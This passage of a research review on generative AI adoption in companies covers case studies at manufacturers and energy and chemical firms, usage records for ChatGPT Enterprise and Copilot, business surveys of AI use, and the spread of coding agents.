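SterTech's actual uses were all for its own staff. Aftonbladet's election chatbots, which had ready-made questions, are an example of use by external users in a fairly structured process. An actual example of the fourth kind is harder to find. The customer and the company would have to solve a problem together that neither fully understands at the start. At SterTech, a bad suggestion could end up in a machine that sterilises hospital equipment.

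The two dimensions are useful because they involve different difficulties. It is much harder to judge whether a summary improved the discussion in an emergent process than to check whether a requirement is in the document in a structured one. With external users, the customer may see a wrong answer before any employee does.

### Conditions for further uses

Amarilli names several conditions that helped SterTech move from one kind of use to the next. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

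| Condition | Evidence at SterTech |
|---|---|
| Early success that gives the project credibility | Staff reported much faster analysis of specifications |
| Flexible technology | The system handled existing document formats, but nobody had yet adapted it for customers |
| Experiments by users | Employees used summaries for discussions, which SterTech had not planned |
| A tool that fits how departments work together | The IT manager described a shared space for several departments |
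| Willingness to question habits | The product manager said the output raised new questions |
| Strategic imagination | Managers had ideas for customer services |
| Trust between company and customers | None, since Amarilli interviewed no customers |

The last two conditions are supposed to explain a move to external users that had not happened. The argument about imagination is also circular, because the managers' ideas are both its evidence and what it is meant to explain.

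The other conditions were present when a second use developed, but we cannot tell which of them mattered because Amarilli did not study a company where use stalled. The software team at TV 2 was free to experiment and still stalled, so that freedom is not enough.

### What seven employees kept and dropped

A student thesis from TU Delft, *Enacting Large Language Models at Work* (Klenk, 2026), shows failed attempts more clearly. Klenk studied seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer, who worked in sales, controlling, marketing, engineering and management assistance. Klenk watched each of them work for about an hour in June 2025 and again about six weeks later, then interviewed them in August. The employees used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The company had guidelines, but employees could largely decide when and how to use the tools.

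| Between the two rounds | Examples |
|---|---|
| Kept | Using AI for research and first drafts, checking the result, leaving out confidential data |
| Added | Saved prompts and automated web research in sales, a picture for a social media post, an explanatory note for the monthly report |
| Dropped | Putting the same question to two chatbots, using Copilot inside Excel, having AI analyse sales data |

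In the first round, the controller who prepared the monthly sales report used AI to analyse the data and draw charts, which caused serious problems. By the second round, the controller was doing this work by hand and using AI to write a few sentences on the main results. The report had never included such a note before because writing it had taken too long.

Other attempts failed immediately. The management assistant asked AI to merge several Excel sheets but ended up merging them themselves. An engineer asked for a document that the AI never produced.

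Each observation lasted only an hour, so people may still have been using practices that Klenk did not see in the second round. Two of the seven were also doing a different task by then. Klenk chose people who already used AI regularly, so the thesis cannot show how many of their colleagues had tried it and given up.

### Roles and routines

The other student thesis, *Redefining the Developer Role* (Falck and Sundell, 2026), covers a much larger company and more recent tools. Falck and Sundell interviewed 25 people (18 developers, three testers and four managers) at the Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna Group in February and March 2026. A contact at the company nominated the participants, which brought in sceptics as well as enthusiasts but also gave the company a say in who took part. The interviews covered only one point in time, so the findings on change rely on what participants remembered.

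In both theses, people spent less time producing work and more time checking it. Half of the 18 developers at Husqvarna saw themselves mainly as code reviewers or software architects, while seven still saw themselves as coders and two were unsure. Klenk describes a "Sandwich Model", in which a person sets the task, AI produces a draft and the person checks and finishes it. Amarilli says little about individual roles, but SterTech's staff could start from a list of extracted requirements instead of from page one, as they had before.

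Some jobs also became broader. Developers at Husqvarna took over work from product owners and project managers, and many participants said that deciding what to build had become harder than building it. At the German company, one salesperson could now do customer research that had previously involved trainees and temporary staff. Looking up addresses may have been tedious, but it taught trainees who the customers were. Managers at Husqvarna similarly worried about where they would find senior developers if juniors no longer learned to program properly.

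The cases differ on whether AI increased cooperation. At SterTech, it reportedly gave departments more to discuss. At the German company, an engineer said they had asked experts inside and outside the company far more often before AI. Developers at Husqvarna also tended to ask AI before asking a colleague, which spared senior staff some interruptions. The difference may be because SterTech's departments were all looking at the same output from one system, while staff at the other two companies mostly used AI individually. However, SterTech's account comes largely from people responsible for the project.

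In both theses, users' routines became more fixed. The German salesperson had learned what a prompt needed to contain and saved the good prompts. Some developers at Husqvarna went much further and kept files of instructions and past design decisions for AI agents to read. They wrote a detailed specification of each new feature and had the agents generate the code. Colleagues could reuse these prompts and files, but neither company had a shared collection. One marketing employee at the German company had received a "cheat sheet" of prompts from a colleague, and developers at Husqvarna complained that they had no common guidelines. Much of the use was therefore still individual, whereas SterTech had built its analysis of specifications into a process.

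### Reliability and existing systems

Nobody in either thesis would rely on AI without checking it. A technical manager at the German company who needed the exact wording of an industrial standard went straight to the original text. One backend developer at Husqvarna said the output might be 90% correct, but the other 10% could cause serious problems. Full-stack and backend developers there agreed that checking AI-generated code often took longer than checking human-written code. All the backend developers were reluctant to let an agent change a live database, where a mistake could destroy data that is hard to restore.

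Amarilli reports no errors by SterTech's system. This is a serious gap, because the company used the system to decide which orders to pursue.

Husqvarna's embedded developers, who write the software inside machines, trusted AI least. All five said it saved them time, but they used it only about three times a day or less, for simple tasks such as completing lines of code. Their code is private and specific to the hardware, so they had to give the AI a lot of context, as did developers at the German carmaker's software site. Models that can take in more code at once should help, but Husqvarna's developers also struggled with poor documentation of old systems and feared that changes would break something else.

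The electronics manufacturer had difficulty using generative AI with ordinary office software. In August 2025, the technical manager said that processing in Excel and Word was "not good yet" and did it by hand. Newer tools may well have solved many of these problems.

SterTech reported less trouble with existing systems, and planning is a likely reason. Its supplier adapted the AI system to the documents the company already received, and the IT department took part in the project. The German employees started with general tools and found the tools' limits when they tried to produce a finished spreadsheet.

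### Little evidence from the shop floor

All three cases concern office and engineering work, as does most of the evidence on how manufacturers use generative AI. Peer-reviewed research on production has mostly examined what companies expect from generative AI or could do with it. *Company perspectives of generative artificial intelligence in industrial work* (2025) reports the views of seven representatives of three industrial companies, who were positive but worried about trust, safety and whether systems would work together. In *Studie zum Einsatz von LLMs im Produktionsumfeld*, Fjodorovs and Gütermann (2025) asked manufacturers which uses in production looked most promising. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a review by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026), describes much of the literature on human-centred industry as still conceptual.

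Two older studies put tools into factories. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) tested assistants at two factories over two years and gathered the views of 40 operators and managers. The assistants were meant to help operators pass on what they knew about machine faults. They ranged from prototypes that researchers operated behind the scenes to chatbots based on language models, so only part of the study concerns generative AI.

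Participants thought the assistants could help them solve production problems faster, but they worried about surveillance and the effort of recording their knowledge. An operator who has just repaired a machine has to spend extra time describing the repair, which may benefit someone on the next shift instead. If managers can read the entry, they can also see whose machine had the fault and how long it lasted. An office worker with a private chat window has less reason to worry about surveillance or extra work.

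The second study, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (2024), found that factory users appreciated having an LLM-powered tool but preferred to ask an expert. The researchers suggest using it when no expert is available, for example on the night shift, when a single operator ran a production line at the factory they studied. Because researchers introduced the tools in both studies, neither shows what happens when a manufacturer adopts one on its own.

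### Did planning or experimenting work better?

SterTech began with a planned project for a specific problem, and the unplanned use depended on that project's output. Amarilli nonetheless writes that SterTech's uses "emerged organically", and argues against a "blueprint" approach, in which companies choose their uses in advance. The case is a good argument for leaving room for experiments once a planned system is running, but it does not show that SterTech would have done better without a plan.

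The German company relied more on experiments. Its employees found uses that suited their jobs and dropped others within weeks, losing little. However, they learned mainly by trial and error, and much of what they learned did not reach their colleagues. Husqvarna also left learning largely to developers' curiosity, and some managers expected them to learn in their free time. As a result, some developers had agents working from detailed specifications, while others did not know there were strategies for writing prompts.

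The better approach probably depends on the task. An employee can try drafting emails with AI without help. Analysing specifications at SterTech required a supplier, access to customers' documents and a decision about who would act on the results, so individual experiments seem unlikely to have led to it. However, a project team planning uses for the whole company might never have thought of the controller's explanatory note.

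None of the three studies can settle the question, because none compares similar groups that differ only in how they chose their uses. Interviews may also make experimenting look more successful than it is. An employee who tries something and gives up a day later may not remember it when a researcher asks, whereas a planned project that fails leaves records such as a contract and a budget. Klenk saw some failed attempts only because they happened during the observation.

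A company with 12 similar sales offices could run a fairer test. It could give six offices a fixed list of uses with training for each, and give the other six the same tools and two hours a week to experiment. Both groups would record every attempt, including abandoned ones. After a year, the company could compare how long each office took to prepare a quotation, how many errors reached customers and how many uses were still in place. It would have to choose the fixed list carefully, perhaps through a systematic search like those some energy and chemical companies have done, because a poor list would make planning look worse than it is.

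## Energy and chemical companies: finding and ranking possible uses

In March and April 2025, two researchers from Tampere University in Finland studied where a mid-sized Nordic energy company could use AI. The company trades energy and works in heating, solar and wind power. Its managers were exploring an AI strategy and wanted to know which uses were feasible.

Sami and colleagues call their method "Adopt-an-AI-Researcher". It has AI researchers and employees look for uses together, because the researchers know what the technology can do and the employees know their company's processes, data and constraints.

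### Six weeks at the company

The researchers spent the first two weeks at the company, four days a week for about six hours a day. They interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and collected internal documents. They spent the third week away, putting together their initial findings, then returned in the fourth and sixth weeks to ask about anything that was still unclear. They submitted an internal report at the end of April and presented the results to the company in May.

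The researchers held 16 group interviews, most about 90 minutes long. They asked which tasks took the most time, where people often made mistakes, how staff made forecasts and which problems staff wanted AI to solve. The groups were small, since only 15 employees from nine functions took part. Four follow-up meetings dealt with the report.

The researchers came away with 41 possible uses, spread over the nine functions like this:

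| Function | Group interviews | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer operations | 2 | 4 |
| Core operations and infrastructure | 2 | 4 |
| Information systems and data integration | 2 | 7 |
| Financial planning and reporting | 2 | 5 |
| Energy markets | 1 | 6 |
| Asset and risk planning | 2 | 6 |
| Workforce planning and training | 1 | 3 |
| Strategic projects | 2 | 5 |
| Business development | 2 | 1 |

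One interview about energy markets led to six possible uses, while two about business development led to one (the total minus the figures for the other eight functions). This doesn't mean that the traders needed AI six times as much, because a function's total also depends on how finely the researchers divided its problems. They can count three similar reports as one use or as three.

### How the researchers ranked the uses

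The researchers sorted most of the uses into five categories and ranked them. The rest were specific to one department.

| Rank | Category | Work that AI would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting | Financial, trading and network reports that staff compile by hand |
| 2 | Document search and drafting | Finding internal files, answering customer emails |
| 3 | Predictive maintenance | Repairing equipment before it fails |
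| 4 | Anomaly detection | Spotting incorrect invoices and other irregular data |
| 5 | Budgeting and forecasting | Revenue planning, trading forecasts, long-term plans |

The ranking was based on the value of solving each problem and whether the company could start on it using its existing data and systems. Reporting and document search ranked highest because the reports and documents already existed, and employees would review the output before using it. The need was also clear from a finance employee's complaint that in manual reports "the same numbers are checked again and again".

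Predictive maintenance and forecasting both needed data that the company did not have in a usable form. The researchers still ranked maintenance third, because failures in the distribution network are expensive. This ranking is a matter of judgement, since a bad trading forecast can be expensive too, and a company that earned more of its money from trading might rank forecasting above maintenance.

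### A plan for 2036

Staff in core operations were working on a plan for 2036. They had to estimate, "as exact as we can", how many customers the electricity network would have and which technology it would use, for example when underground cables replace overhead lines. Better forecasts were among the needs employees raised most often, so forecasting looked like a strong candidate for AI.

The first obstacle was that the company had not brought together the historical records a forecast depends on. It had more than 100 software platforms, so customer numbers might be in one and cable repairs in another, with a different name for the same district in each. Somebody would have to connect the systems and tidy the records before a model could use them. The IT staff had little time for this. One of them said that many processes still had no error handling "because the amount of work is so big".

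The forecast would also be hard to validate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 against the facts until 2036, whereas an accountant can check an AI-written report against the ledger in a few minutes. The planners could test a model by having it predict 2025 from data up to 2015, but they would need the same historical records to do so. A reviewer could still reject an absurd figure, but would struggle to tell whether 52,000 customers was a better estimate than 48,000. Human review, which made reporting a fairly safe place to start, therefore offers much less protection here.

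Forecasting ranked fifth. A better language model would not necessarily move it up, because companies usually calculate forecasts with statistical models or other kinds of machine learning. The same is true of predicting equipment failures. A language model might explain the forecast or draft the text of the plan. The list of 41 uses therefore partly covers AI in general, although Sami and colleagues present them as uses of generative AI. They are not comparable with the 25 types of task in Kemell's study of seven software companies, where employees were already using generative AI.

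Ranking uses by how soon a company can start them favours those its present data allow, and a company that stops there will miss uses that could be worth more. Suppose automatic reports cost €30,000 to introduce and save €60,000 a year. A forecasting tool would save €400,000 a year, but only after the company had spent €500,000 on its data. Over the first three years of use, the reports would bring a net gain of €150,000 and the forecasts €700,000. It would still make sense to begin with the reports.

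Sami and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending that companies first improve access to data and the connections between systems. Companies would then introduce tools for reporting, search and checking, with a person approving the results, and move on to forecasting and monitoring once the data are good enough.

### Two demonstrations

The researchers built demonstrations of two uses from the second category. Both rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer.

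One demonstration used earlier correspondence and internal documents to draft replies to customer emails. An employee had to check each draft, edit it if necessary and approve it before it was sent. The other demonstration answered questions about the company's documents and cited the source files.

In an initial test, the email system's drafts scored 89% on BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, when each was compared with an example reply. This does not mean that 89% of the drafts were correct. A draft saying that power will be back on Tuesday could score highly against an example that says Thursday, but the difference matters to the customer. Before relying on the system, the company would need to know how often the drafts contained errors, how many of those errors employees caught, and whether checking a draft was quicker than writing the reply.

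### A list of possible uses is not adoption

At the end of the project the company had a list of possible uses, a ranking and two demonstrations, but it had not adopted any of the uses. The demonstrations were not part of anyone's regular work, and the other uses existed only on paper. In the October 2026 version of their paper, 17 months after the presentation, Sami and colleagues still leave testing the two systems in everyday use to future work.

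The researchers who designed the method also applied it and judged the result, which they call "initial evidence" that the method is feasible. This modest claim is fair, since they completed the interviews and produced a ranked list. But nobody compared that list with one the company could have drawn up in a few internal workshops, so it is unclear whether the method produced a better one. The simplest follow-up would be to count how many of the 41 uses employees now rely on.

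The interviews were almost certain to produce a long list of possible uses, because the interviewers were supposed to steer the discussion towards AI and asked employees for a "wish list" of problems it could help solve. Employees may also have missed cheaper remedies. For example, the finance staff who keep checking the same numbers might only need one shared spreadsheet that everyone trusts.

The choice of participants may also have affected the findings. The senior employee responsible for AI selected them, joined many of the interviews and sometimes helped clarify their answers. Participants may have been reluctant to tell that person that AI would be a waste of time in their department. Most participants were senior, and the researchers accept that junior staff may be underrepresented. A department head may know that a report takes three days but not which part of the work causes the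 delay.

The researchers recorded and transcribed only eight of the 16 interviews and took notes in the rest. They used all 16 to draw up the list, but their detailed analysis of themes covers only the eight transcripts. Manual work was the most frequent complaint in those transcripts.

A search can also begin with the technology. *GenAI in the Energy Sector*, an earlier study, explains generative AI and its potential for energy companies generally before it turns to uses for the grid operator TenneT. A general list may suggest uses that employees would not think of, but the company still has to compare them with its own data and systems. Similar criteria seem to apply outside energy. Sami and colleagues cite research by Saarikallio and colleagues on software organisations, in which data readiness, people and fit with existing work also influenced the choice of uses.

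### Chemical producers

Chemical companies have published a lot about their own AI tools, but there seems to be no detailed independent study of how one of them adopted generative AI. *Entrepreneurial Orientation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby, 2025) measured adoption at 136 small and medium-sized chemical firms in Central Europe, but it covers AI of all kinds.

For *Artificial Intelligence in the German Chemical and Pharmaceutical Industry*, Daubenfeld, Hasselbach and Just surveyed people at German companies in 2020 and 2025. The share who said their company used AI rose from 34% to 76%, and by 2025 generative tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and company chatbots were a major reason. Only 57 people completed the second survey. The researchers found respondents through professional networks and LinkedIn, and large companies were overrepresented, so the true share may well be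 lower.

In 2025, 88% of respondents rated IT security and data protection as a relevant obstacle to AI, 28 percentage points more than in 2020. Chemical companies have to be especially careful with their formulas. A coating's value may depend on the exact proportions of seven ingredients, and the law protects a trade secret only as long as it stays secret. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it doesn't protect a formula that a chemist pastes into a public chatbot. An internal chatbot keeps the formula away from outsiders, but the company still has to make sure that the chatbot doesn't reveal it to employees who shouldn't see it.

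Mistakes can also be dangerous. In the EU, suppliers of hazardous chemicals must give their business customers a safety data sheet that describes the hazards and how to handle the product. If an assistant gives a liquid's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, as 50°C instead of 15°C, the liquid will seem much less dangerous than it is. Rules on ingredients and permitted uses differ between countries and change over time, so an answer that was correct last year may be wrong today.

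**Merck KGaA.** The closest thing to an outside study is *Rethinking Knowledge Brokerage* (2025), in which Wohlschlegel, Jussupow and colleagues studied experts at a large "science and technology company" who regularly used a language model developed for research and development in their field. The researchers found that the model helped people recall knowledge, made it easier to approach other experts and served as a simulated discussion partner. They describe these findings as preliminary.

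The company appears to be Merck KGaA, the German chemicals and pharmaceuticals group. In *From tool to knowledge broker* (2025), Beckmann, a Merck executive, describes the same three roles and says they come from a joint project with the Technical University of Darmstadt in Merck's electronics business. If this is the same project, the company helped to study its own tool, so the research is not fully independent.

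According to Beckmann, researchers used the tool to look up earlier projects, internal terms and regulatory requirements. He gives the hypothetical example of a chemist who is developing a material for chip makers and needs advice from an application engineer. The tool could explain the engineer's concerns in the language of chemistry and suggest questions to ask. But the chemist might be satisfied with the tool's answers and never call the engineer. At the small German electronics manufacturer that Klenk studied, one engineer consulted experts less often after starting to use AI.

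Merck KGaA also has a general assistant for all employees. Its *Data, digital & IT strategy*, an unaudited part of the 2025 annual report, puts the number of monthly active users at more than 32,000, over half the workforce. This is evidence of individual use, but an employee who asks one question a month counts as much as one who asks 50 a day. The company says the assistant costs over 90% less than ready-made products, but this saving doesn't measure the value of the work people do with it.

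Beckmann says employees must assess the output critically and make decisions themselves. The group also has a code of digital ethics and an advisory panel. A chemist would need more specific instructions to know which formulas she may enter.

**BASF.** All the evidence here comes from the company. *Putting AI to work*, which BASF published in November 2025, describes PlantGPT, an assistant at the company's acetylene plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Plant workers and engineers can ask it about the site, and new employees can use it for training. BASF built it with thousands of documents, including safety procedures. The company's researchers have another tool, QKnows, which searches more than 400 million documents, including patents, scientific literature and BASF's own research reports. The first version of QKnows dates from April 2023.

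BASF says both tools help people find information faster, but it gives no figures for time saved, errors or number of users. For PlantGPT, errors matter most. If the collection contains both the 2019 and the 2025 version of a procedure for shutting down a pump, the assistant has to use the right one. The energy company had the same problem with data readiness, but an error here could have more serious consequences.

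BASF's ethical principles require human oversight of AI and forbid it from making autonomous decisions that materially affect employees. The company's *Artificial Intelligence in Brand Management* warns that AI-made communication material cannot currently be copyrighted, and says that using AI images internally carries the least risk. Neither document covers whether a plant worker may act on PlantGPT's answer before reading the procedure.

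Clariant, a Swiss producer of specialty chemicals, uses AI for reporting, the category that the researchers ranked first at the energy company. Schneider and Rolker report in *From Vision to Reality* that Clariant uses its AI assistant, Clarita, to help prepare its integrated report. Investors can ask questions about the 2025 report using a public chatbot on Clariant's *Interactive Report* page, where the company recommends checking the answers against the original.

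## What companies use it for: interviews compared with usage records

Interviews depend on what people remember and think worth mentioning. An employee who used AI last week to correct 15 emails and plan one unusual project will probably talk about the project. Usage records, the supplier's logs of how people use its product, include all 15 emails, but they don't show why she wanted help or whether she sent them.

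### What people do with ChatGPT Enterprise

ChatGPT Enterprise is a paid version of ChatGPT that an organisation manages centrally for its staff. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's records of organisations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026. To compare jobs and tasks, they looked at each organisation six months after adoption.

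The analysis of jobs covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. The analysis of tasks is smaller, with 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages, because the software that sorts messages into 60 types of task was available only from the end of October 2025. No researcher read individual messages.

In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text with ChatGPT. Nearly half did "technical digital work", which seems to mean asking how to do something with software or a device, since coding has its own categories. Large shares also drafted messages, asked for an overview of a topic, did research, planned, analysed data, or asked legal, financial or tax questions.

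The ranking changes if we count messages instead of users. An accountant might ask one tax question and send 20 messages while working on the wording of a report. Each task has one user, but the report accounts for 20 times as many messages. Documentation, technical help and message drafting made up large shares of all messages. Many people asked legal and tax questions, but these made up only a small share.

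Industries differed in the tasks people tried. Financial and tax questions were much more common in finance and insurance, and marketing tasks were more common in retail than in manufacturing. The industries differed much less in the share of messages sent for each task, because staff in all of them used most of their messages for the same few kinds of writing and technical help.

### Who uses it

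At the average organisation, engineers and other technical practitioners made up only about 11% of weekly users. Executives, founders and partners made up 9%, finance and marketing staff about 5% each, and sales staff 4%. Studies of software teams therefore cover a fairly small share of the people who use such a tool.

Managers and directors were the largest seniority group, at about 24% of weekly users, and early-career workers and trainees were the smallest, at 7%. About 30% of weekly users had a job title that was missing or too vague to show their seniority.

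These figures don't show which group is most likely to use ChatGPT, because the records don't include how many people each organisation employs in each role. Suppose a company has 500 weekly users, of whom 120 are managers and 35 are juniors, roughly the shares above. If it employs 300 managers and 40 juniors, then 40% of its managers and almost 90% of its juniors use ChatGPT.

Early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation. Analysts and marketing staff also sent more than average, while managers and executives sent fewer. The lower figure for managers fits the interviews at SoftHouse, the Danish software company, where managers handed less work to AI than engineers did. But message counts are an imperfect measure of how much work people hand to AI, because junior staff may need more attempts than senior colleagues to get a usable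 answer.

### Which companies buy it

Chatterji and colleagues also linked a random sample of customers to the accounts of US public companies. They compared 417 adopters with 11,784 companies that they could not match to a ChatGPT Enterprise account. In 2024 the two groups looked like this:

| Median company | With ChatGPT Enterprise | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
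| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |

Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt the product in a given year than other companies. But among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. Companies with a lot of plant and equipment per employee were generally less likely to adopt it than otherwise similar ones, which may partly explain why there is so little evidence from factory floors.

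A company in the right-hand column may still use AI, such as Microsoft's Copilot or ChatGPT on employees' private accounts. The comparison shows who buys this product, and large companies may buy it more often because they are more willing to pay for central administration.

Earlier investment may matter too. Adopters had typically spent more per employee on research in previous years. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, estimates that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a US firm's job adverts that were for remote work in 2021–22 increased the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. He attributes this to remote work making firms build digital systems and hire people who later helped them introduce AI. However, adverts show what firms want from new staff, and many employees use AI even though their job descriptions don't mention it.

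### Seven times as much text

ChatGPT Enterprise customers produced seven times as much output in March 2026 as in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues measure output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Organisations that were already customers in June 2025 produced about four times as much as before. With total output in June 2025 set at one unit, the growth divides as follows:

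| | June 2025 | March 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers by June 2025 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Later customers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All customers | 1 | 7 | 6 |

About half of the growth came from organisations that already had the product. In early 2026, use accelerated at the same time among organisations that had adopted it in different quarters. Something that affected all of them, such as better models or new features, probably contributed, because newer customers should have lagged behind if growth came only from staff gradually getting used to the tool.

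The usage records don't measure what happened to the text after it was generated, so they can't show effects on productivity. Seven times as much output isn't necessarily worth seven times as much. One employee might get the email she wants at the first attempt, using 150 tokens, while a colleague needs five attempts and uses 750 tokens for an email that is no better. Output also rises if a new model gives longer answers, even if nobody reads the extra paragraphs.

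OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two, who work at universities, as contractors. The company has an interest in showing that its product has spread widely, but outsiders could not have done the study without its data.

The narrow scope of the data is a bigger problem for the comparison with interviews. The records cover one product and leave out private accounts, other suppliers and people who never log in. They would not include the heavy use of ChatGPT at Dinoco, the German carmaker's software site, because the company had no licence.

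### A check against Microsoft Copilot

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a check using data from a different supplier, Microsoft, where the researchers work. They used software to classify 175,274 requests that people sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. Almost 60% were for information or for improvements to existing text. Editing text alone accounted for almost a quarter of all requests, and general questions for about a tenth.

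The mix varied a good deal between occupations:

| Occupation | Improving text | Asking for information | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development and IT | 17% | 37% | 20% |
| Engineering and architecture | 19% | 39% | 10% |
| Human resources and administration | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Customer support | 32% | 29% | 2% |
| Marketing and advertising | 35% | 26% | 2% |

Even software staff asked Copilot Chat for information almost twice as often as for help with programming. They may well use a separate coding assistant for code. The pattern also matches interviews in which German developers said a chatbot had replaced web searches for many technical questions.

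When Counts and colleagues matched their categories to OpenAI's earlier figures for ChatGPT at work, writing was the most common use in both. About a third of the information Copilot users looked for was specific to their company, which is possible because Copilot can search a company's own files, emails and meeting transcripts.

Between June and September 2025, the share of requests for information fell from 38% to 33%, while the share for improving text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. The researchers suggest that people may be moving away from using chat as a search engine. However, the number of requests for information could still have risen if total use grew. For example, if a company's staff made 380 requests for information out of 1,000 in June and 495 out of 1,500 in September, the share would fall from 38% to 33% but the number would rise by 30%.

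The usage records and the interviews seem to conflict on whether people use AI to make decisions. "Making decisions and solving problems" is among the most frequent activities in the Copilot data, but none of the interviewees at the three German organisations used AI to make decisions. The category comes from a US government list of work activities and is very broad, so it includes asking why a spreadsheet formula fails. It could also include asking for the drawbacks of two suppliers, though the person asking may reasonably feel that she made the choice herself.

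The Copilot study leaves out educational institutions, data that Microsoft keeps in Europe under its EU Data Boundary, and uses outside the chat window, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook. It therefore can't directly confirm what researchers heard in German companies. The study also shows how much work Copilot isn't used for. Its researchers estimate that activities absent from the Copilot data, such as assembling products, make up 57% of work in manufacturing and 37% in banking.

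### How many firms use AI

A supplier's records cannot show how common AI use is, because they cover only its customers. Statistical offices survey firms of all kinds, but their results depend heavily on the question they ask.

From September 2023 the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to about 18%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old question did not cover simple tasks like drafting emails. It therefore left out much of the writing that dominates the usage records.

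The survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI. Willison (2026) documents the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*: the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. More firms have since answered that they do not know whether they use it, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The last figure before this change, 24.6%, is therefore the best one to compare with earlier surveys. The consultancy Kent Applied reports it in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, using the Census data.

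Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of several listed AI technologies, such as text mining, speech recognition or software that generates language.

| Survey | What it asks | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, late 2025 | AI used in the past two weeks to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| US Census Bureau, 21 September to 4 October 2026 | AI used in the past two weeks in any business function | 24.6% |
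| Eurostat, 2025 | Use of any listed AI technology, firms with ten or more employees | 20% |

The 2025 figure for European firms is twice the American one, but the two are not directly comparable. The American question left out ordinary office use, and the American survey included the very smallest firms, which Eurostat leaves out. None of the three questions is limited to generative AI, so a factory that uses image recognition to find scratches could answer yes to all of them.

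These percentages also give a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 30,000. In the American survey, Willison calculates a recent average of about 41% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23% for those with fewer than five. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

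The same working paper supports the usage records with data that did not come from an AI supplier. The most common tasks for generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of all firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms workers used AI although the firm reported no use of its own. Some of this use may be unapproved, but in a small firm the owner may not have counted a chatbot as part of a business function.

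Other sources give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. That figure measures access rather than use, and it appears to come from customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, who may be keener on new software than other firms.

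### From chat to agents

Agents are the biggest change since the interviews of early 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* examines use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can also draft documents and analyse data. The paper covers organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise and smaller ones on the ChatGPT Business plan. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 63.3% of these organisations' combined output from Codex and ChatGPT, but only 17.3% of their active users had used Codex.

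Both figures can be correct because a few people produce most of the text. In a team of ten engineers, for example, nine might use only the chatbot and produce 1,000 tokens each, while the tenth uses an agent that produces 91,000. The agent would then account for 91% of the team's output, but its share of each engineer's output would average only 10%. The actual figures for engineers were 88.3% of the total and 26.8% for the average user, compared with 17.6% and 1.9% for legal staff.

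The change was recent. In the ChatGPT Enterprise records, which end in March 2026, the chatbot still produced the vast majority of output. The customer mix may explain part of the difference, but Codex's share of the average engineer's output had also grown fivefold since the start of the year.

At OpenAI, the share of output from Codex in functions such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. Other organisations will probably take longer, because these employees had training, had no limits on their use and worked for the company that made the tool. But habits can change quickly, so the June figures are likely to understate the use of agents in December 2026.

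Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that larger companies are ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents may have meant quite different things by "scaling up".

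Kemell and colleagues concluded that people used generative AI mainly as a personal assistant. That is clearly out of date for the heaviest users, but it still described most people well in June 2026, since about five in six active users in these organisations had not used Codex in four weeks. Of those who used it in the week before 11 June, two thirds never had two agents working at once.

It is harder to tell whether companies have built agents into their processes. One sign is the use of "skills", sets of instructions that people can save, reuse and share with colleagues. In one week of June, 30.4% of the organisations' active Codex users used at least one skill. They made up at most about 5% of everyone who used either product that month. The count also includes skills that come with Codex, such as generating images, and may include skills that only their author uses. Most delegation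 to agents therefore still looks like individual use.

However, usage records would miss many uses that companies have built into their processes. Companies often connect a language model to their own software through a programming interface, but the ChatGPT Enterprise study leaves this use out. SterTech's system for reading customers' specifications came from an outside supplier and would not appear in a record of employees' chats.

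### Uses found in interviews and in records

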